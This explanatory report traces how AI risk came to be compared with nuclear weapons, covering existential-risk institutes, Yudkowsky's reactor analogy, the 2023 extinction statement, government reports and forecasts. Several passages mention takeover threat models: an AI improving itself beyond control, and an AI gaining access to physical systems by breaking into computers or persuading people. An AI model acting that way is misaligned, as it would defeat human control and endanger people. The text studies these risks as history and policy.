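The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that a broad ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground. Yudkowsky and colleagues also thought such a treaty would be hard to enforce. Joy's own argument gives this objection some support, because if a few people with the right knowledge can build something dangerous, inspectors have much less to look for than they would with uranium. But Joy was partly wrong about the materials AI needs, since the most capable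 systems now depend on enormous data centres.

### Six small institutes

| Institute | Founded | Founders | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI since 2013) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Private donors, later including the investor Peter Thiel |
| Lifeboat Foundation | 2002 | Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur | Small donations |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | £1.3 million from James Martin, 2006–2012 |
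| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Small grants and donations |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Seed money from Tallinn |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | Volunteer labour, then $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 |

The Singularity Institute began with the aim of building AI rather than warning about it. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive, and he hurried out a new version of his design for a superhuman AI in time for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, two months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, shows how the institute's purpose changed. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to realise that a superintelligence would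 not necessarily follow human morality, but until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The 2010 mission included improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology, and by 2013 the institute planned to build an AI itself only "as necessary".

The institute had little money. A 2006 fundraiser in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 was important to it, and in 2009 it lost nearly $119,000 to theft. Much of its influence came through LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009, which became a main source of recruits. Several large donors first learned of the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

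The early Singularity Institute (SIAI) showed little interest in the kind of political control that physicists had wanted for the atomic bomb. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error.

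Bostrom made the nuclear comparison more explicit. The abstract of his 2002 paper on existential risks describes nuclear holocaust as a well-known threat and nanotechnology and machine intelligence as new ones. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of sudden disasters, above nuclear war, which shows how much the field then owed to Drexler. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks.

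The Lifeboat Foundation took up the subject soon afterwards. Klien founded it in response to the attacks of September 2001, and its early plans included refuges in space. Its AIShield programme, intended to protect people against unfriendly AI, was one of many, and others dealt with asteroids, engineered diseases and terrorism. The foundation grouped AI with nuclear attack but did not develop the comparison.

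Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that James Martin, a wealthy writer on computers, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and that a small part of it paid for Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute. At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked largely on the ethics of improving human abilities. Sandberg (2024) writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the researchers had worried about AI for years before it became a core part of their academic work. It became one after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI grew larger than he had planned.

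That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan, and compares humanity facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". The institute had already held its first conference on AI, in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke. It had also hired its first technical AI safety researchers.

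Of the six, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had the closest professional connection to nuclear weapons. Its founders were risk analysts who in 2013 published a model of how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. The following year Baum compared the decision to build a general AI with the decision to conduct the first atomic test, because both meant weighing a benefit against some chance of destroying everything. Baum is less convinced by the paperclip story. He told Ough that AI now seems to be developing into many systems instead of a single one that takes over the world, although he was reluctant to call the earlier forecast a mistake.

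The Cambridge centre began with a conversation in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, told Price, a philosopher, that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. In 2012 they published an article asking whether people could keep an AI "in the box". Price then brought in Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees had given civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. The book covered the luck of surviving the Cold War, then the dangers of newer technologies, including superintelligent machines.

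Tallinn, who had earlier given money to the Singularity Institute, also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which gave him ties to three of the six institutes. Shortly before the Future of Life Institute's public launch in 2014, Tegmark published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They compared it to the arrival of a superior alien civilisation but did not mention the atomic bomb.

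These institutes were tiny for their subject. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by an American charity evaluator, put the budgets of the Oxford institute and MIRI at about $1 million a year each. It also found that neither had paid much attention to how governments might use advanced AI against each other. Dario Amodei, who advised on the project and now heads Anthropic, thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. The early institutes therefore compared AI with the bomb mainly as a possible cause of extinction, and said much less about it as a cause of rivalry between states.

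### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky's best-known use of nuclear history is in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) and came out in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. His main fear was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI, and would build one they mistakenly believed was friendly.

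The example is Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago in 1942. The pile contained uranium and about 45,000 blocks of graphite. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. After *n* generations, N initial neutrons become N × *k*ⁿ.

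A change in *k* of about a tenth of one per cent can therefore make an enormous difference. After 10,000 generations, a *k* of 0.9994 leaves about one neutron for every 400 at the start, while a *k* of 1.0006 produces about 400 for every one.

Fermi's team approached the threshold slowly, adding material layer by layer, then pulling out a control rod a little at a time. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* retells the events of 2 December. At 11.30 am an emergency rod crashed into the pile and shut it down, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3.25 pm he ordered the control rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times.

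Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first was that people should not confuse the speed of research with the speed of what it produces. Physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it worked, the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. The second was that steady progress can produce a sudden jump. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, the process will eventually die out, but at 1.0006 it will continue without human help. Researchers who were improving an AI at a constant rate might see nothing unusual until the average passed 1.

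In a long debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008 and later became a book, the economist Robin Hanson objected that bursts in which several things improve one another usually run out quickly. His objection is consistent with the physics. Neutrons multiply inside a pile, but they do not add uranium to it, so *k* stays roughly where the operators set it. An AI that rewrote itself would be changing its own *k*, which might rise as the AI became a better designer or fall as it used up the easy improvements. The reactor shows that thresholds of this kind exist, but it gives no reason to think that AI has one and no way to calculate where it would be.

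Yudkowsky later took a different lesson from the same event. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, emphasises how few safety measures Fermi had. The reactor had no containment building and stood in the middle of a large city. The science adviser James Conant is said to have turned white when he heard.

Fermi's understanding of the reaction kept Chicago safe. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor come out after a delay, and this lengthened the doubling time to two minutes. If *k* had risen about 0.65 per cent above 1, the reaction would no longer have depended on those late neutrons and would have grown too fast for anyone to stop. Fermi knew this and kept *k* well below that level.

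The supplement argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood his pile. It admits that Fermi could have been wrong, and points to a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that released three times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged one of the ingredients. This argument is better than the one from 2008 because it applies whether AI improves suddenly or gradually.

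### What they took from the nuclear movement

Rees, who had taken part in the Pugwash conferences and knew Rotblat, is the clearest personal link between the two movements. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is another link, since Rachel Bronson was its president when she wrote her history with SJ Beard, a researcher at the Cambridge centre. They treat the scientists who worried about the bomb during and after the Second World War as the true founders of existential-risk studies.

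The Oxford institute, which aimed to help prevent existential disasters, named two of its meeting rooms after men who had helped prevent a nuclear one. Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Vasili Arkhipov prevented a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The institutes also adopted many of the atomic scientists' methods, such as private conferences, public warnings and advice to governments. At this stage they wrote papers and looked for donors, but did not take up mass protest. Bertrand Russell, by contrast, had helped start a large campaign for nuclear disarmament and, because he thought the press was losing interest in ordinary campaigning, a smaller group devoted to civil disobedience.

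After August 1945 nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb would destroy a city, but the institutes had to rely on arguments and thought experiments to show that AI was dangerous. Yudkowsky acknowledged that they also had no statistics for estimating the annual probability of an AI catastrophe.

The atomic scientists' other advantage was expertise, since Szilard, Franck and Rotblat had worked on the bomb. Bostrom was a philosopher, Rees and Tegmark were physicists, and Yudkowsky had taught himself after leaving school. GiveWell noted in 2015 that few people working on the problem had much experience of machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Sandberg recalls that AI researchers doubted whether there was any real science in AI safety, and that the Oxford institute began publishing at their conferences partly in response.

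Some people who warned about AI later helped develop it. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, for example, both spent time at the Oxford institute before helping to create a training method that uses human ratings of an AI's answers. Most large language models now depend on this method. Many of the atomic scientists, by contrast, warned about the bomb after they had built it.

### The transhumanist background

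Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Anders Sandberg, one of the Oxford institute's first researchers, belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group that flourished online in the 1990s. Its members hoped to resist decay indefinitely, and its name is a play on "entropy". Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the Singularity Institute sponsored the association's conferences in 2004 and 2005.

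In *The Visioneers*, the historian Patrick McCray places Drexler among a group of American scientists and engineers who responded to 1970s fears of limits to growth with plans for space colonies and nanotechnology. This history helps explain why the same people expected so much good and so much harm from technology. It also makes their warnings somewhat more credible, because they had hoped for superintelligence and had no obvious wish to find it dangerous.

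In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of these ideas, argued that transhumanism and several related movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and encouraged companies to race towards powerful AI. Bostrom had answered the charge about eugenics two decades earlier in an FAQ for the transhumanist association, in which he condemned the coercion and racial assumptions of the old eugenics movement.

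The charge became harder to dismiss in January 2023. Bostrom learned that Torres had found an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996. It claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology in which he called it disgusting and repudiated it. According to Ough, some of the institute's staff disapproved of the apology, and Torres and others treated both the email and the apology as evidence for their case. Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere.

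The email has no bearing on whether an AI with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. The transhumanist background matters more to how the institutes rank disasters. Bostrom has argued that the future could contain an immense number of happy lives, so losing it would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. On this view, a danger that might leave no survivors deserves much more attention than a nuclear war that might leave many. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has less reason to rank the two dangers so far apart.

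Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the Oxford institute, told Ough that much of its work was poor, and that it was a mistake to divide existential risk into separate categories such as AI, disease and climate. She would instead look at the institutions and incentives that produce all of these risks. The institute's supporters usually reply that this is a reasonable aim, but that a small group pursuing it is unlikely to achieve much soon.

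### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2018 the Oxford institute won a grant of £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by one of Facebook's founders, and by about 2019 it had around 40 staff. It closed on 16 April 2024. Its final report attributes the closure to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The philosophy faculty, to which it belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Researchers left without being replaced, and much of the large grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg writes that getting one small, already approved grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails.

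Oxford has given no detailed explanation. In its public statement, it mentioned only a review of the best structures for research. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and had denied that the 1996 email played any part.

Some former staff put part of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator there who became the first executive director of the Cambridge centre, wrote that being uncooperative had seriously and constantly harmed the institute. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management and his neglect of relations with the university.

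The order of events supports an administrative explanation better than one based on scandal. The hiring freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email. It also began before the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency business run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor whose fraud embarrassed many people in the field. The email and the collapse may still have made a rescue less likely. The institute's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and continues as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

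## How did the comparison reach governments?

The comparison reached governments mainly through the people who run AI companies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought it to technology entrepreneurs in 2014, and in May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put AI alongside nuclear war. Ministers, security analysts and the United Nations took up the comparison within months. Some take it as a reason to restrain AI, as governments tried to restrain the bomb, and others as a reason to build AI before China does. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison "ubiquitous in government rhetoric" and thinks it has prevailed over some fifty others, including those with electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

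### Musk and the first officials

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. In early August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He mentioned only the size of the danger, not Bostrom's discussion of the Baruch Plan.

Musk kept repeating the comparison. In October 2014 he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested national or international oversight, and in March 2018 he called it "far more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he and Musk helped found OpenAI. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London in 2023, collects such remarks.

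Officials heard the warning early but did little about it. In October 2015 Bostrom and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke at a United Nations meeting in New York on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A year later a White House report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. When Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI in July 2017, Doug Ducey of Arizona was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they would regulate. By contrast, the British government promised in its AI strategy of September 2021 to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, although it proposed few measures against it.

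OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Politicians could now try the technology themselves, and well-known AI researchers began to say publicly that they had underestimated how fast it would improve.

### One sentence in May 2023

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in San Francisco in 2022. On 30 May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

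The center wrote the text. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, had started the project. He told PBS that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. He also said that an AI could be a threat without being conscious or setting its own goals, and that he was not committed to one particular way things might go wrong.

Hendrycks kept the statement to one sentence because he thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. A single sentence was also easier to agree on, since people could sign it whether they feared terrorists misusing AI or an AI that nobody controlled. The statement asked for no particular action. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which people could reject without denying the danger.

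More than 350 people signed at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most prominent:

- Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic;
- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists;
- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI;
- Martin Hellman, a pioneer of modern cryptography who had also spent decades warning about nuclear war;
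- Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and several professors at Chinese universities.

The president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the oldest American foreign-policy institutes, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. No leader of Meta, which was then building some of the best-known open models, signed it.

Read literally, the sentence puts AI among the problems that deserve priority worldwide, but does not claim that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill people, or would kill as many. The claim grew stronger as other people repeated it. The center's own press release had the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose (2023) wrote in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the signatories wanted society to treat AI as a risk "on a par with pandemics and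 nuclear wars". On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", which many signatories may well have believed but which was not in the statement they signed.

In the press release, Hendrycks also said that people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb. He said the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needed the same level of effort. The scientists' conversations are an odd model for success, since Szilard's early talks about secrecy failed when one laboratory in Paris refused to join in, and the treaties that did some good came after the weapons were built.

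The statement succeeded as publicity. The center wrote in its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that the statement was meant to make extinction risk a respectable topic of discussion. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud to the European Parliament. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. A week later he held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Their declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction or nuclear weapons.

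### AI and the Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Each January a board of experts sets its hands to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself, represented by midnight. The setting is a judgement, not a measurement, that combines every danger the board considers into a single number.

AI appeared in the board's statements soon after Musk's tweet. According to SYNENERGENE, a European project on synthetic biology, the board named AI in January 2015 among the emerging threats behind its decision to move the clock from five minutes to midnight to three. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board wrote more specifically that AI could create risks on a global scale, "particularly for use in robotic weapons". The board has focused more on this danger of misuse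 than on the danger that most concerns the existential-risk institutes.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the existential threat from AI "highly contested", noting that some respected experts now feared for humanity's existence while others found this highly speculative and a distraction from present harms. The board argued that AI can do physical damage only through devices that act on the physical world, so if somebody connected ChatGPT to the nuclear launch button, the existential threat would come from the nuclear weapons and not from the AI. It added that people could still create such a threat by putting AI in charge of important physical systems.

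This is a sensible way to assign blame when people decide what to connect, although victims would care little whether the fault lay with the warhead or with whatever launched it. It also doesn't answer the institutes' argument that a capable AI would have its own reasons to gain that access, by breaking into computers or persuading people to help.

The latest setting, from 27 January 2026, is 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. It had been 90 seconds in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* includes "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" in a list of apocalyptic dangers, after nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The board blames the change mainly on hostile and nationalistic great powers and the collapse of agreements between them. Its passages on AI, including a longer discussion in *Disruptive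 technologies*, cover four concerns:

- armed forces are adopting AI, possibly including systems that would advise on using nuclear weapons;
- somebody might use AI to design new diseases;
- false information makes it harder to deal with every other threat;
- the Trump administration has revoked an earlier presidential order on AI safety.

The board does not mention superintelligence or an AI escaping human control, so people who cite the 85 seconds as the atomic scientists' verdict on unfriendly AI are reading too much into it.

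Individual board members go further. Daniel Holz, a physicist who directs a laboratory for existential risk at the University of Chicago, called AI an extremely urgent threat in September 2026 and compared its power to that of the atom. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published his remarks and described AI in the headline as the atomic bomb of this era. When an interviewer asked him about researchers who put the chance of extinction at about 10 per cent, he welcomed the fact that people around the world could at last discuss such risks.

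### RAND and the State Department

RAND, where Wohlstetter and Schelling had worked on deterrence, turned to AI risk after Jason Matheny became its president in July 2022. Matheny was one of the few people who had worked on both extinction risk and national security. He had published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and later run the American intelligence agencies' research fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had also supported the Oxford institute, gave RAND more than $15 million, largely for work on AI and biological threats.

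In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to report the results of safety tests. *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped draft these parts of the order. Some critics thought a think tank should not help write rules on a subject while taking money from a donor with strong views on it. RAND replied that its donors did not control its conclusions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

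RAND's most practical contribution concerns theft. Training an AI produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In 2024 RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal it, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop most operations by the most capable states. Soviet engineers still had to build the bomb after Klaus Fuchs described it to them, but a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

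RAND has been cautious about the nuclear comparison. In a 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd began with the discovery of fission, which showed physicists a clear technical path to a weapon. They argued that governments have no comparable clarity about general AI. They set out five problems that it might create for national security:

1. One country might suddenly gain a decisive new weapon.
2. Military and economic power might shift more gradually between countries.
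3. People without expert training might become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act on their own, against human wishes.
5. The race itself might make war more likely, even if nobody ever built such an AI.

Only the fourth is unfriendly AI. Three of the others are about rivalry between states, which GiveWell had found neglected in 2015.

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a $250,000 study from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. The study was for the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which normally works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and employees of AI companies, and published their report in March 2024. They wrote that advanced AI could "destabilize global security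 in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons".

The report treated weapons and loss of control as two separate routes to catastrophe, and warned that in the worst case either could threaten human extinction. Its main proposal was to limit the computing power used to train AI models. A new federal agency would require a licence for training above one level of computing power and forbid it above a higher level, which Congress might set just beyond what the best models of the time had used. The report also suggested tighter control of advanced chips, and prison sentences for the most serious breaches, possibly including publishing the weights of powerful models.

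The government did not adopt the limit, and outside experts thought from the start that Congress was very unlikely to agree to it. The report carried a notice that it did not represent official views, but news reports often described it as a government warning of extinction. The $250,000 commission shows that weapons officials thought the question worth studying, but not that they agreed with the report's conclusions. The interviews with company employees were anonymous, so readers could not judge how typical the employees' fears were.

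The nuclear comparison had begun as a warning about AI, but by the end of 2024 more people in Washington were also using it to argue for developing AI quickly. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build general AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### The United Nations

Guterres took the 2023 statement to the Security Council's first meeting on AI that July and supported a new body modelled partly on the IAEA. The UN has since set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which every country can discuss how to govern AI, but neither can inspect a company or stop a project.

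The subject returned in September 2026, after resignations at AI companies and calls by some of their leaders for a slowdown. On 16 September Guterres urged competitors to cooperate. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) quotes his warning that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that he listed loss of control over AI among the existential threats to humanity. That threat is closer to the institutes' central fear than anything in the Doomsday Clock statement. President Trump had just played down the danger, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

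On the same day Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres, told the news agency AFP that the world should regulate AI as it regulates nuclear weapons. Tonga had nominated A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon. According to the fullest account, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) in the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas, she feared that the world was close to a third world war, in which AI would add to the danger from nuclear weapons. She said that humanity's most important tasks were to give up those weapons and to regulate AI. She wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement, and counted on her friendship with Trump to help.

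What this would mean in practice is unclear. A candidate nominated by Tonga is unlikely to have wanted an AI version of the NPT, which gives five countries privileges. A-Baki admitted that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem, but did not promise to try to change which five countries hold a veto. Baruch and Gromyko had argued about the same veto eighty years earlier. One of her rivals, Rafael Grossi, already ran the IAEA.

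Guterres made a milder comparison when he addressed the Security Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named nuclear energy, along with aviation and medicine, as a technology that people trust because governments held its makers to account. He asked countries to agree on minimum standards for the most advanced systems, common ways to test them, and independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted a framework for managing the risks within a year. Nuclear power is a less dramatic model than the bomb but a more useful one for regulating AI, because regulators license private companies to run power stations, and private companies also build most advanced AI.

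### The institutes in 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, but others are still operating, and newer organisations have joined them. The table also includes the *Bulletin* and RAND, which predate the field, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded to study technological competition with China.

| Institute | Founded | Scale of the danger | Main worry | Favoured strategy |
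|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 1945 | One of several man-made threats to civilisation | Military and other misuse | Talks between the United States, Russia and China |
| RAND | 1948 | Possibly catastrophic, but very uncertain | Rivalry, misuse and loss of control | Prepare for several outcomes; protect models from theft |
| MIRI | 2000 | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Loss of control | An international halt |
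| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | A possible global catastrophe, like nuclear war | Several risks together | Risk analysis; measures that help against more than one danger |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | One of several possible causes of extinction or collapse | Several risks together | Research and advice to governments |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Could end human control, and perhaps humanity | Loss of control | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public accepts it |
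| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2018 | Potentially catastrophic | Misuse, rivalry and loss of control | Rules for developers; agreements between states |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | 2021 | The balance of world power is at stake | Rivalry | Keep the United States ahead of China |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | A global priority alongside nuclear war | Loss of control and rivalry | Safety research, nonproliferation and deterrence |
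| ControlAI | 2023 | Human extinction | Loss of control | A ban on superintelligence |

Each group's main worry largely explains its strategy. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI expect that nobody could control a superintelligence, so they see little value in having the right country build it. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest a suicide race with no winners. Schmidt's think tank cares most about who wins, and it considers a halt that China might ignore more dangerous than going ahead.

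The Center for AI Safety tries to take seriously both what an uncontrolled AI would do and what an enemy would do with a controlled one. Hendrycks, who drew attention to the risk of extinction in 2023, wrote a strategy with Schmidt in 2025 that relies on rivals deterring one another. A government can hold both fears, but they conflict when it must choose between slowing down for safety and staying ahead.

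### Who pays

Most of the money for this work has come from people who made their fortunes in technology. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and mainly spends the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded the Oxford institute, RAND, MIRI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety, which received more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million of grants in its 2025 round, most of them for AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a joke cryptocurrency that turned out to be worth about $665 million.

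Nuclear work relies on older foundations. The Carnegie Corporation of New York has supported it for decades, and the broadcaster Ted Turner paid for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, founded in 2001. The MacArthur Foundation was long the biggest donor, but in 2021 it announced it would leave the field.

| Source of money | AI risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private donors, per year | Somewhat over $100 million in 2024 | About $47 million around 2020; perhaps $30 million after MacArthur left |
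| Governments | £100 million to start Britain's AI safety institute in 2023; up to $10 million for the American one in 2024 | About $2.5 billion a year for American nonproliferation programmes; over €400 million a year for the IAEA's regular budget |

These figures are rough, since donors classify grants differently and several institutes work on both dangers, but they clearly show that private donors now give several times as much for AI risk as for nuclear risk. Buterin's gift alone equalled about fourteen years of nuclear philanthropy at the earlier rate. Governments, however, spend far more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons than they have spent on AI safety.

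The institutes' agreement is weaker evidence because they depend on a few donors. MIRI, a center in San Francisco and a group at RAND all warn about AI, and they may have reached that view separately, but a single foundation chose to support all three. The donors also have a stake in the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit. Some critics suspect that such donors exaggerate the danger to make their companies look important or to bring in rules that would burden smaller competitors. That suspicion does not fit all the grants well, because MIRI and several other groups the donors have funded want to stop the companies from building their main product.

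## Is the danger from AI as great as that from nuclear weapons?

Most people who have estimated both dangers think AI is more likely than nuclear war to wipe out humanity. They disagree about which is more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population. Estimates for AI also vary far more than those for nuclear war. Well-informed people have put the chance of an AI disaster this century at from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

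### People who estimated both dangers

The best comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, about half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and the rest were experts on particular dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, joined mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because it could not reward a correct prediction of extinction after the event, it partly rewarded people on the longest-range questions for predicting other participants' answers.

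The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, specialists | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
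| Extinction, specialists | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare because the same people estimated both dangers. The specialists' figures come from two small groups, with AI experts estimating the danger from AI and nuclear experts the danger from nuclear weapons.

The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* recounts how months of argument failed to bring experts and superforecasters to agreement. The experts gave higher estimates of the risk from both AI and nuclear weapons. That may be because they know more, but people also tend to enter a field because they already think it important. About four in ten experts and about one in ten superforecasters had attended an event of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading risk.

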